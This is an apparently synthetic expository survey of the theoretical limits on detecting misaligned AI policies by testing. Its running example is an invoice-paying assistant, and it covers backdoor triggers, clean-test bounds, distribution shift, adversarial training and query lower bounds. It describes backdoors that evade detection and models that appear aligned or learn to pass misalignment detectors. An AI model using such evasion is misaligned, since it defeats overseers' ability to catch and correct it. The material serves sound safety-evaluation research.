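# Limits on detecting misaligned AI policies when the policy or the tests are chosen adversarially

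## What is the evaluator trying to detect, and who chooses the policy and the tests?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system would do something harmful in use. The evaluator can run only finitely many tests, and the system may later face far more situations than were tested, so a verdict always depends on an assumption about how the tested cases relate to the rest. Ordinary quality control makes the mild assumption that the tested items are a fair sample of the whole. That assumption fails when someone has chosen the system, the tests or the conditions of use to defeat the evaluator. Researchers in learning theory and cryptography have proved many results about this situation, including that some kinds of evaluator cannot succeed at all.

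Suppose a company buys an assistant that reads incoming invoices and pays the genuine ones. The assistant works well, except that it pays invoices from new suppliers with foreign bank accounts without checking anything. These made up one in 10,000 invoices in the developer's tests, but they make up one in 20 in the foreign markets where the company is expanding.

The assistant's *policy* is the function, possibly random, that turns each input (an invoice) into an output or action (pay, refuse, ask a human). The *evaluator* is whoever judges whether the policy is safe. The *failure set* contains the inputs on which the policy behaves unsafely, here the foreign invoices from new suppliers. The evaluator's test inputs come from the *test distribution*, and inputs after deployment come from the *use distribution*. The *failure rate* is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution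 lies in the failure set, so the same policy can have a failure rate of 0.01% in the tests and 5% in use. If someone made this assistant by tampering with an honest one, an invoice on which the two versions differ is a *trigger*.

Such a gap can arise without anyone planning it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. In that case the evaluator wants to know the risk in use, which is the share of inputs in the failure set times the average loss there, plus the share outside it times the average loss outside. If a wrongful payment counts as a loss of 1 and everything else as 0, the invoice assistant's risk in use is 0.05, which is 500 times what the estimate from the tests would be.

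*Total variation distance*, the standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the tests are 90% domestic invoices, 9.99% foreign invoices from familiar suppliers and 0.01% foreign invoices from new suppliers, while the proportions in use are 70%, 25% and 5%. The largest difference is for the event "domestic invoice", which has a probability of 90% in tests and 70% in use, so the distance is 0.2. The failure set is itself an event, so the failure rate in use can exceed the failure rate in tests by at most 0.2. This bound is not very helpful, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the use distribution cannot compute it.

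Total variation distance also measures how well anyone can use test results to tell two policies apart. Suppose a safe policy and an unsafe one are equally likely beforehand, and their distributions of test results are at distance t from each other. Then the best possible guess is wrong with probability (1 − t)/2, which is no better than a coin flip when t is zero.

### Five tasks that go by the name of detection

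Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles already distinguish some meanings of "detecting a failure". *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: falsification (finding a disturbance that makes the system violate a safety property), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. For AI policies, it helps to distinguish five tasks.

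| Task | What would count as success with the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the policy is unsafe | A correct yes or no about the assistant as a whole |
| Find an unsafe input | One invoice that the assistant wrongly pays |
| Flag an unsafe input on arrival | An alarm about this invoice before the money leaves, with few false alarms |
| Estimate the failure rate in use | A number close to 5% |
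| Mitigate | Safe payment decisions, with no verdict on whether anyone tampered |

An evaluator who finds an unsafe input has shown that the policy is unsafe. But an evaluator can also learn that a policy is unsafe without finding such an input, for example from a leaked memo saying that the assistant has a trigger but not which invoices set it off. A search that finds nothing does not show that the policy is safe. An accurate estimate of the failure rate may not settle whether the policy is safe either. If the true rate is 0.01% and the estimate only has to be within one percentage point, an estimate of zero is accurate enough, even though the policy is unsafe.

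Flagging looks like the hardest of these jobs because it has to work in real time, but it lets the evaluator see the suspicious input itself. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) chose this task for their theory in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because the evaluator has that input. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had already shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden change that a trigger activates) that no efficient evaluator can detect from the model alone. However, a flag only helps if somebody can still stop the action.

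Any theorem about mitigation must require some accuracy as well as safety, because an assistant that refuses every invoice is safe but useless. The level of accuracy required greatly affects whether mitigation is feasible.

### Who chooses last

The adversary in these problems can be the policy's maker, such as a contractor who plants a backdoor, or whoever supplies the inputs, such as a fraudster who writes invoices. It can also be the policy itself. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes the worry that a model in training might start to appear aligned so that training doesn't change its real goal. Often there is no literal adversary. In the proofs, a guarantee against an adversary is one that holds for every policy, or every input, within stated limits.

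What the adversary can achieve depends heavily on the order in which people choose. Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and three policies, each of which fails on exactly one input. The evaluator can run one test.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that fails on A | caught | missed | missed |
| Policy that fails on B | missed | caught | missed |
| Policy that fails on C | missed | missed | caught |

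For the same table, the evaluator's chance of catching the policy depends on who chooses first and what each side knows. The chance is 0 if the evaluator announces the test before the maker picks a policy, and 1 if the maker commits first and the evaluator knows which policy it is. If the evaluator draws the test at random, and the maker knows only that there will be a draw, every policy has a 1/3 chance of being caught.

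A fraudster who has learned which row the company bought picks the column last and needs only one bad input. The failure rate hardly matters in this case, because a failure set that covers 0.01% of invoices is as useful to the fraudster as one that covers 5%, provided the fraudster can find it.

Christiano and colleagues give a less obvious example of how much the order of choices matters. Each function in their example outputs 1 on exactly one of a huge number of inputs and 0 everywhere else. The evaluator receives a function and one input, and must tell whether somebody changed the function's answer at that input. Suppose the attacker sees the trigger before choosing even the original function. The attacker can then choose an original that outputs 1 at the trigger and a tampered version that outputs 1 at some other random place. The evaluator sees a function with its 1 in a random place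 and an unrelated random input, just as it would in an untampered case. (A small adjustment covers the event that the two places coincide.) No evaluator can do better than chance, however much computing power it has. This strategy would make the run-time detection game that Christiano and colleagues go on to study pointless, so in that game the attacker must fix the original function before the trigger is drawn at random.

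### What the evaluator can look at

In the three-input game, the evaluator either knew the row or did not. Real evaluators are somewhere in between. With *random samples*, the evaluator sees the policy's outputs on inputs drawn from the test distribution. With *chosen queries*, the evaluator makes up the inputs, and an *adaptive* evaluator picks each one based on earlier answers. Both are *black-box access*, since the evaluator sees only outputs. *White-box access* adds the policy's full description, such as the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). An evaluator may also have the *training record*, meaning the data, code and logs from the policy's training.

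In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) define similar levels of access for auditors of prediction programs. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts five-year survival. At the first level, the board sees only patients and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's predictions for those patients. At the third, it can query the program about patients it invents, and at the fourth, it can read the code. They prove that a predictor can withstand every audit at the first two levels while being only moderately more complex than the auditors. Once auditors can make queries, the predictor's complexity can no longer stay polynomial in the auditors' complexity and the precision of the audit, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument for letting auditors query the algorithms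 that courts use. Their theorem concerns predicted probabilities, not failure sets, so it does not show that queries will find a trigger.

Authors use the names of the access levels differently, so a claim about "white-box" evaluation is easy to misread. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model's written chain of thought as gray-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) allows it under black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) places training data under white-box access, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Brundage and colleagues put them in a separate category, "outside-the-box". The separate category is better for theory, because a proof that an evaluator cannot find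 a trigger by reading the weights does not settle whether the training data would reveal it.

According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators seldom if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training, and they rarely had more than a few weeks to test. *AI Forensics* names the model's owner as the typical white-box investigator. So for now, theorems about white-box evaluators mostly apply to a developer's own staff.

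### What the evaluator can assume

Access alone is not enough. An evaluator who has tested A and B knows nothing about C unless something rules out some of the policies that behave well on A and B. Without any such restriction, all eight patterns of safe and unsafe behavior on the three inputs are possible. Suppose instead that A, B and C are payments in increasing order of size, and the evaluator knows that if the assistant fails on one payment, it also fails on every larger one. Testing C then settles whether the policy is unsafe. The evaluator can announce this test in advance, so it no longer matters whether the policy or the test is chosen first.

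The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions that the evaluator treats as possible. The class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every pattern of yes and no answers on them. The usual measure of how rich the class is is its *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, the size of the largest set it shatters.

Threshold functions are the simplest case. Each one marks a payment as unsafe if it is at least some amount a. A threshold of 400 euros marks a payment of 500 unsafe and a threshold of 600 marks it safe, so the class shatters a single point. No threshold marks a smaller payment unsafe and a larger one safe, such as 500 and 900 euros, so the class cannot shatter two points and its VC dimension is 1.

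Interval functions mark a payment as unsafe if it lies between a lower and an upper limit. Given two different payments, an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters two points. With payments of 300, 500 and 900, no interval covers the outer two and leaves out the middle one. The same is true of any three points, so the VC dimension is 2.

When the VC dimension is low, a few answers rule out many possibilities. Vaughan (2011), in *Infinite Function Classes and VC Dimension*, counts m + 1 patterns for thresholds on m points and m(m + 1)/2 + 1 for intervals. For ten payments, that is 11 and 56 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns. In general, the number of patterns that a class of VC dimension d produces grows no faster than m to the power d.

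This makes a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee possible, a notion that goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). The learner sees m inputs drawn at random from some distribution, with their correct labels. For any distribution and any true function in the class, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a function whose error rate on further inputs from the same distribution is at most ε. Valiant also wanted the learner to finish in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps.

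The proof for thresholds is short. The learner places its threshold anywhere between the largest payment labelled safe and the smallest labelled unsafe. It can misclassify more than a share ε of payments only if no sample fell into a strip of probability ε just below the true threshold, or none fell into such a strip just above it. With m samples, each of these events has probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Their sum is therefore at most δ if m ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/δ). For 1% error with 95% confidence, 369 samples are enough. For other classes, Vaughan gives a number of samples of order (1/ε) log(1/δ) + (d/ε) log(1/ε), which grows linearly with the VC dimension d.

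These bounds assume that the class contains the true function, and they are much weaker when it may not. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) shows that the largest gap by which true error exceeds measured error, across all functions in the class, is on average at most the square root of 2d(ln m + 1 − ln d)/m, where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of samples. For intervals and 10,000 samples, this limit is about six percentage points.

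An approximately correct detector can still be unsafe, because an adversary would put the trigger among the few inputs it gets wrong. A detector that calls every invoice safe has an error of 0.01% on the test distribution, far inside a 1% tolerance, but it misses the whole failure set. VC dimension has the same limitation, since it measures how hard it is to learn a function up to a small error. Functions with a single exception have VC dimension 1, because none of them can output 1 on two inputs at once. Thresholds also have VC dimension 1, and one announced test is enough for them, but the same is not true of single exceptions, where one announced test catches nothing if the adversary chooses the function afterwards.

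### Learning with catastrophes

An early formulation of the problem in AI alignment is Paul Christiano's 2016 model of learning with catastrophes, which are events so bad that they must not happen even once. Standard machine learning cannot reliably rule out such events without strong statistical assumptions, and Christiano wanted to rely on weaker ones.

In the model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each produces a transcript of the agent's observations and actions, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle can judge whether a transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. For the invoice assistant, the oracle might be an accountant who looks at a made-up invoice and at what the assistant did with it. A transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations that it should have been able to handle.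 During real episodes there is no time to ask the oracle, and a single catastrophe means failure. Two numbers describe a learning method: the probability of a catastrophe, and the reward it earns if none happens.

With unlimited calls to the oracle, we could run the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If a transcript was catastrophic, we would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. This process eventually ends if the learner is competent, but the search is impractical because the number of possible environments is exponentially large. Christiano's practical substitute was a second agent that plays the part of the environment and wins whenever the transcript is catastrophic. If it loses N games in a row, the real episode goes ahead, in the hope that it will not trigger a failure the opponent could not find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues later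 took up this approach in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), for cases where good average performance is not enough.

The model assumes that someone can recognise an unsafe transcript, but leaves open how to find one. That assumption is doubtful for strong systems, whose harmful actions may look harmless to a human judge. Christiano proposed that the judge be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent in training. The model also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. One reader objected that this fails if the oracle looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, because some environment will produce the bad outcome whatever the agent does. Either the oracle must judge the agent's decisions, or the environment must be restricted.

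In 2018 Christiano listed three approaches to worst-case safety: adversarial training, verification and transparency. By then he had narrowed the target to what he called malign failures, in which a system stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. He had set aside cases where a system merely performs badly in a new situation.

He did not think that adversarial training would be enough as it stood. If the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, failures will occur in the world that no tester had time to find. Verification avoids this search by proving that no bad input exists, but such proofs are very hard to get for complex models. They also need a formal statement of what counts as bad, which nobody knows how to write for most harms.

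Christiano argues for transparency, which means looking inside the model, because training only makes a model competent at what it exercises on the training data. A malign failure needs competence, so the computation behind it must already be running during training, under conditions that happen to keep it harmless. An evaluator might therefore find it by studying the model on ordinary training inputs, without guessing the trigger. But a developer who keeps training away the failures that transparency reveals may end up with failures it does not reveal. Christiano advised anyone at all unsure of their methods to treat a single discovered failure of this kind as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

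## How much do clean results on random tests prove?

Most evaluations end as Christiano's training game does, with the system going into use after enough tests without a failure. If the tests are independent random draws and the failure set has probability ε under the test distribution, then m tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. The invoice assistant fails on 0.01% of test invoices, so 1,000 tests all miss its flaw 90% of the time, 10,000 tests 37% of the time, and 30,000 tests 5% of the time.

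The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. Since (1 − ε)^m is at most e^(−εm), it drops to 5% or less once εm reaches ln 20, which is about 3. A policy with a failure rate above 3/m would therefore fail at least one of m tests with at least 95% probability. After 1,000 clean tests, the evaluator can rule out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. Srivastava instead assumes a failure rate of 0.1% and calculates how many tests it takes to see a failure. The first failure appears after 1,000 tests on average, but a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 2,996 tests, and a 99% chance requires 4,606.

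This limit holds for every policy, so the evaluator does not need to assume a hypothesis class. It holds even if the maker knows the test distribution and the evaluator's whole method, as long as the maker cannot predict which invoices will be drawn. If the maker gets the list of test invoices, the limit no longer holds, because an assistant can be correct on those invoices and wrong on all others. The evaluator must also recognise a wrongful payment on seeing one. If an accountant notices only half of them, the set of failures the test can detect is half as large, and the limit doubles to 6/m.

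Even when all of this holds, clean tests put only a weak limit on the failure rate for heavily used systems. Suppose a company will process a million invoices and wants the expected number of wrongful payments to be less than one. It needs a failure rate below one in a million, and confirming that at 95% confidence takes about three million clean tests, three times the number of invoices it will process.

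Many AI systems also choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input can get a safe answer on one run and an unsafe answer on another. The formula still works if ε is the chance that a randomly drawn input, answered once, gets an unsafe answer. But one safe answer to an input does not show that later answers to it will be safe. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

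The wording of a request also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Using a method that needs the model's weights, they estimated that the most harmful rewording of one request raised Llama's chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. So the failure rate on a fixed list of prompts, each tried once, can be a poor guide to whether a persistent user will get a harmful answer.

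### When use differs from testing

This limit applies only to inputs like those in the tests. To extend it to use, the evaluator needs an assumption that relates the distribution of inputs in use to the distribution in testing, for example that no input is more than B times as likely in use as in testing. The failure rate in use is the sum of the probabilities in use of all the inputs in the failure set. Each of these is at most B times that input's probability in testing, so the failure rate in use is at most B times the failure rate in testing. After m clean tests, the failure rate in use is therefore at most 3B/m, with 95% confidence.

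| Clean tests | Limit on the failure rate in tests | Limit in use if B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

For the invoice assistant, B is 500, because invoices from new foreign suppliers make up 0.01% of tests and 5% of use. With 30,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure rate in use would be 5%, which equals the assistant's true rate. Total variation distance gave a weaker guarantee in this example, allowing the failure rate in use to exceed the rate in tests by 20 percentage points however many tests are run. The limit based on B keeps falling as clean tests accumulate.

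B is hard to know. A company could compare the mix of suppliers in its old and new markets and assume that invoices of the same type look alike everywhere. This approach might be reasonable for a business expanding abroad, but not if a fraudster writes the invoices. Suppose a particular invoice, down to the last character, has a one in a trillion chance of turning up in a test. A fraudster who sends that exact invoice every time makes B at least a trillion.

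An evaluator who can draw tests from any distribution could instead try to guess where the failures are. *Online Learning 2*, a post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, assumes that the evaluator's guess contains a "grain of truth". In the simplest version, the guess is a distribution that gives each unsafe input at least 1/a times its probability among the unsafe inputs the policy would meet in use. Each test drawn from the guess then finds a failure with probability at least 1/a, so about 3a tests are enough to find one with 95% confidence, however rare failures are in use.

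With a = 1,000, that is 3,000 tests, even if the policy fails only once in a billion uses. But one guess has to work for every policy the evaluator might face, and finding such a guess may be very difficult, according to the post. A maker who knows the guess can put the failures where the guess assigns the least probability.

### The smallest error any estimate can have

Srivastava proves a limit for every passive evaluator, meaning one who only sees the policy's outputs on m random draws from the test distribution. The proof compares two policies. One is safe, and the other behaves identically except on a failure set that has probability at most ε in tests and at least δ in use. If L is the difference between the average loss on the failure set and the average loss elsewhere, the two policies' risks in use differ by at least δL. Any method of estimating the risk in use has an expected error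 of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two policies.

The proof starts with a single test, which can distinguish the two policies only if it falls in the failure set. The total variation distance between the two distributions of results is therefore at most ε for one test and 1 − (1 − ε)^m for m tests. If both policies were equally likely beforehand, an evaluator guessing which one produced the results is wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)^m/2. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying this error by the probability of a wrong guess gives the bound.

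With ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.1, L = 1 and 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.023, nearly a quarter of the 0.1 gap between the two risks.

A more direct argument doubles the bound. When no test hits the failure set, both policies produce the same results, so the evaluator reports the same number for both. The distances from that number to the two risks add up to at least δL. This happens with probability at least (1 − ε)^m under either policy, so the larger of the two expected errors is at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)^m, or 0.045 in the example. If the true risks are 0 and 0.1, an evaluator who runs no tests and always reports 0.05 is off by exactly 0.05 in both cases. So 1,000 tests can reduce the worst-case expected error by at most a tenth.

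The bound shrinks toward zero once there are many more than 1/ε tests. With 30,000 tests, Srivastava's version is about 0.001. This is consistent with the limit based on B. In the example, the failure set is 1,000 times more likely in use than in tests, so B is at least 1,000. If B is 1,000, the limit 3B/m is 3 after 1,000 clean tests, which is too high to rule out any failure rate. After 30,000 clean tests it is 10%, and it keeps falling with more tests.

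The theorem assumes that the two policies are indistinguishable outside the failure set. Srivastava constructs such policies but does not argue that ordinary training produces them. A real system that mishandles new foreign suppliers may also make small mistakes with familiar ones, which an evaluator could notice. But an evaluator who relies on such traces assumes that the policy was produced in a way that leaves them, and a maker who wants to hide a flaw will try to leave none.

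### Many possible environments

Sometimes the evaluator knows which distributions, or environments, the policy might face, but not which one it will face. Our company might sell the assistant in 50 countries and know the mix of invoices in each. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask how many tests it takes to estimate the average loss in every such environment at once. Let k be the number of environments and α the permitted error (the paper uses m and ε, which already have other meanings here).

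If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator can do little better than test each one separately. Wu and colleagues prove this with k environments that each contain a single input. The policy's failure probability on each input is independently either about α above or about α below one half, where α is small. Testing one environment gives no information about the others, and finding out whether its failure probability is above or below one half takes on the order of 1/α² tests. The evaluator therefore needs on the order of k/α² tests in total (m/ε² in their notation). Estimating only the loss in the worst environment doesn't help, because the evaluator doesn't know which environment that is.

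Real environments usually overlap, so one test can cover several of them. Suppose the evaluator draws all tests from a single distribution q. For an environment p, the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* of p from q is the average of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² over inputs z drawn from q. It is zero if p and q are the same, and it grows quickly if p often produces inputs that q rarely does. If the evaluator chooses q to make the largest divergence across a list of environments as small as possible, that largest divergence is the list's *χ²-radius* V. V is 0 for identical environments and k − 1 for k environments with no inputs in common.

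The choice of q matters a lot in the invoice example. Suppose the home market has the same mix of invoices as the developer's tests, with 0.01% from new foreign suppliers, and the expansion markets have the same mix as the invoices seen in use, with 5%. If the evaluator draws tests only from the home market, the divergence of the expansion markets is about 25, almost all of it due to new foreign suppliers. If half the tests come from the home market and half from the expansion markets, the divergence is about 0.07 for each.

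In the testing protocol, the evaluator draws tests from q and records the loss on each. To estimate the average loss in environment p, the evaluator multiplies the loss on each input z by the weight p(z)/q(z) and averages the results. The weights correct for q sampling some inputs more or less often than p does. The evaluator uses the same tests for every environment and changes only the weights. A few very large weights could distort a simple average, so the evaluator splits the tests into blocks, averages the weighted losses within each block and reports the median of the block averages.

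On the order of (1 + V) log(k/η)/α² tests are enough to put every estimate within α of the truth with probability at least 1 − η. The required number of tests now grows only logarithmically with the number of environments, k, and Wu and colleagues show that this logarithmic growth is necessary even if V is at most 1. In the invoice example, 1 + V is at most 1.07 with the mixed tests. With home tests alone, the corresponding factor is about 26, so the same guarantee would need about 24 times as many tests.

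Certain evaluators provably need on the order of V/α² tests, which almost matches the number the protocol uses. This lower bound assumes overlap, meaning that no environment gives any input vastly more probability than q does. Some such condition seems necessary. Suppose an environment has a special region with a probability of 0.1% in use and one in a billion under q. The ratio of a million makes the divergence about 1,000, yet the region can change the average loss by at most 0.001. An evaluator who only needs the average to within 0.01 can ignore the region, so V greatly overstates the number of tests needed. Whether a lower bound in terms of V holds without the overlap condition is an open problem.

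That neglected region may be the one that matters for safety. An estimate of average loss that is accurate to within one percentage point can miss a catastrophe that occurs once in every thousand uses. Reducing the permitted error, α, to 0.01% multiplies the number of tests by 10,000, because the number grows with 1/α². When a policy passes every test, fewer tests are needed, because the upper limit on its failure rate, 3/m, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of tests, m. The protocol also requires the evaluator to know every environment exactly, so it gives no guarantee for a country that was not on the list.

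### Selection among candidates

Developers usually test several versions of a policy and release one that passes. A policy that fails on one input in 1,000 passes 1,000 random tests about 37% of the time. If five such policies have independent results, at least one passes 90% of the time. This selection weakens the 95% limit. A policy with a failure rate of 0.3% passes 1,000 tests only 5% of the time, but at least one of five such policies passes 22% of the time.

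If the developer fixes the candidates before anyone draws the tests, the evaluator can correct for the number of candidates with a modest number of extra tests. With five candidates, allowing each bad one a 1% chance of passing instead of 5% keeps the chance that any bad candidate passes to at most 5%. For a failure rate of 0.1%, this takes 4,606 tests instead of 2,996. Even a million candidates would need only about 16,800 tests, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

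The remedy fails if the developer uses the test results to build the next candidate. Each new version then depends on the tests used to judge it, and training that adjusts millions of weights to pass those tests in effect chooses among an enormous number of candidates. Drawing fresh tests after the developer has settled on a version restores the guarantee for that version.

An evaluator's confidence in a policy that passes should also depend on how common safe policies are. Suppose one candidate in ten is perfectly safe and the others each fail on one input in 1,000. A candidate that passes 1,000 random tests then has only a 23% chance of being safe, and one that passes 3,000 has a 69% chance.

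MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses this kind of reasoning to distinguish two ways of using a test for misalignment. Suppose 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass the test. Out of 100 ideas, about nine aligned and nine misaligned models would pass. So a developer who discards each model that fails and tries another random idea until one passes ends up with an aligned model half the time.

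Now suppose the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and that a small change of weights would turn any misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training will probably make that change, so the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10%. MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you ask strangers to translate a sentence, the first to succeed is probably a French speaker. But if you put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the first person to walk past will look up the translation.

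The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about what training would do. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test can also change the share of models that are aligned. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test, times how much likelier aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example this is 1/9 times 9, which gives even odds. If training on the test made every model pass but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the test could no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones, but the developer would still be better off because a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. This might happen early in training, before a model is capable enough to fake its answers. It seems much less likely for a capable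 model that already has other goals.

A reader who commented on MacDermott's post pointed out another weakness, also raised in the reply, which is that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass in either case, and that model will be aligned only 10% of the time. The number of discarded models is therefore important evidence. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of alignment, but a pass after many failures should worry the evaluator. MacDermott accepts that the method achieves little with a weak test. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

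### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close each safe answer came to being unsafe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to forecast the worst failure in a deployment much larger than the test. It measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), that spreads out the very small probabilities.

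They then take the ten highest-scoring queries and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions these points lie close to a straight line. With 1,000 test queries, the line runs from roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Extending it to the top 0.001% forecasts the score of the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

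Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that tried to get Claude models to give instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also got useful forecasts of power-seeking and self-preserving choices, though only on multiple-choice questions. The largest deployments they checked were about 1,000 times the size of the test set.

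This forecast goes far beyond what the 3/m limit supports. After 900 clean tests, that limit is 0.33%, which is compatible with 300 failures in 90,000 uses. The forecast can be stronger because it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in use, and that the riskiest queries in use continue the line through the riskiest test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between testing and use, or attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

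In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the assumption can fail without any attacker. They took real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts can go badly wrong when a kind of risky prompt is common enough to appear in use but too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in a hundred million is of this kind, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred.

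Someone who tampers with a policy can create this situation on purpose. Suppose the invoice assistant has almost no chance of making a wrongful payment on ordinary invoices, but always pays an invoice that contains the trigger. Unless a test contains the trigger, the scores and the forecast are the same as for the untampered version. Near misses help predict failures only if both come from the same weaknesses, which need not be true of failures caused by a backdoor.

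A maker could also shape the scores themselves. As a safety measure, Schwarzer and Niekum trained models so that their worst failures could be forecast more accurately. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. With a rule that blocked training signals that would raise a risk score, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. In a run without that rule, the squared error still fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

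## Does it help if the evaluator chooses its own questions?

Most random tests use ordinary invoices. A set of a thousand misses the invoice assistant's flaw 90% of the time, but a single made-up invoice from a new supplier with a foreign bank account exposes it. An evaluator that writes its own tests can therefore do far better than random testing if it thinks of the right kind of invoice. If it has no idea where the failures are, choosing the questions may not help.

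Suppose the assistant checks every invoice properly, except that it always pays invoices with one particular reference code. The code has five characters of 8 bits each, so there are 2^40 possible codes, about 1.1 trillion. The evaluator can test any code and use earlier answers to choose the next one. But until it tries the right code, the assistant answers exactly as a safe one would, so each answer only rules out the code just tested.

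An adaptive evaluator that uses no randomness could write down all its questions in advance and be just as likely to hit the trigger. Until it does, it asks this assistant the same questions, in the same order, as it would ask a safe one. If the maker drew the trigger at random, T different questions hit it with probability T/2^40. More generally, if each input has probability p of being in the hidden failure set, T questions find a failure with probability at most Tp. Adaptivity helps only after the first failure, or if the policy's safe answers differ from those of a policy with no failures.

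*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives a version of this argument without any random draw. A learner must identify one unknown string of n bits by asking about strings one at a time. An adversary answers "no" each time, which remains consistent with every string the learner hasn't asked about, so the learner may need 2^n − 1 questions.

Angluin also studied a much more powerful kind of question, the *equivalence query*. The learner proposes a complete description of the unknown set and receives a counterexample if the description is wrong. An evaluator could propose that the failure set is empty, and would get either a confirmation or an unsafe input. If there are N candidate sets, the learner can propose the set of inputs that more than half of the remaining candidates contain. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of the candidates, so about log₂ N questions are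 enough to identify the set. However, nobody can answer such a question about an AI policy without already knowing whether it has failures. Angluin's practical substitute is to check the proposal on random inputs, which gives only the approximate guarantees of random testing.

### Why randomising the questions does not rescue the evaluator

An evaluator can also draw its questions at random, so that the maker cannot prepare for them. *Yao's minimax principle* limits how much this helps. Using a randomised test plan is equivalent to picking a fixed plan at random. Suppose policies are drawn at random in such a way that every fixed plan gives the wrong verdict at least 3/8 of the time. A randomised plan then also errs at least 3/8 of the time on average over those policies, so there must be at least one policy on which it errs that often.

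So we can prove a limit on all evaluators by finding one way of drawing the policy at random that makes it hard to catch, and checking every fixed plan against it. In the game with inputs A, B and C, if the policy fails on a randomly drawn input, any fixed test has a 1/3 chance of catching it. Therefore no way of drawing the test can give every policy more than a 1/3 chance of being caught.

Wu and colleagues use the principle to show that even very simple policies can be impossible to certify. Their policies are *Boolean circuits*, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn n input bits into one output bit, where 1 means failure. The evaluator knows that the circuit is small, with a number of gates proportional to n, and may ask about any inputs. It must estimate the number of failing inputs to within M, with probability at least 2/3 for every such circuit. This is impossible if the number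 of questions times 2M + 1 is at most 2^(n−2).

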